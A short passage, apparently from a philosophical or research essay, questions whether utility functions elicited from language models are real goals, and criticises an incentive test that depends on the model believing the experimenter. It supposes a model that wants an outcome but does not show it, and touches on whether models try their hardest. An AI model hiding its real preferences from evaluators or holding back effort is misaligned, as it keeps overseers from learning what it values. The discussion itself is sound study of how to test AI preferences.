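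This is a serious objection to treating the utility functions as goals. On Davidson's view of content, a "preference" that affected nothing except answers to questions about preferences would hardly be a preference for the outcomes. But the incentive test works only if the model believes the offer, and a language model has little reason to think that a well-written essay will cause the promised outcome. A model that wanted the outcome but distrusted the experimenter would do the same work as a model that didn't care. The model may also already be trying as hard as it can.
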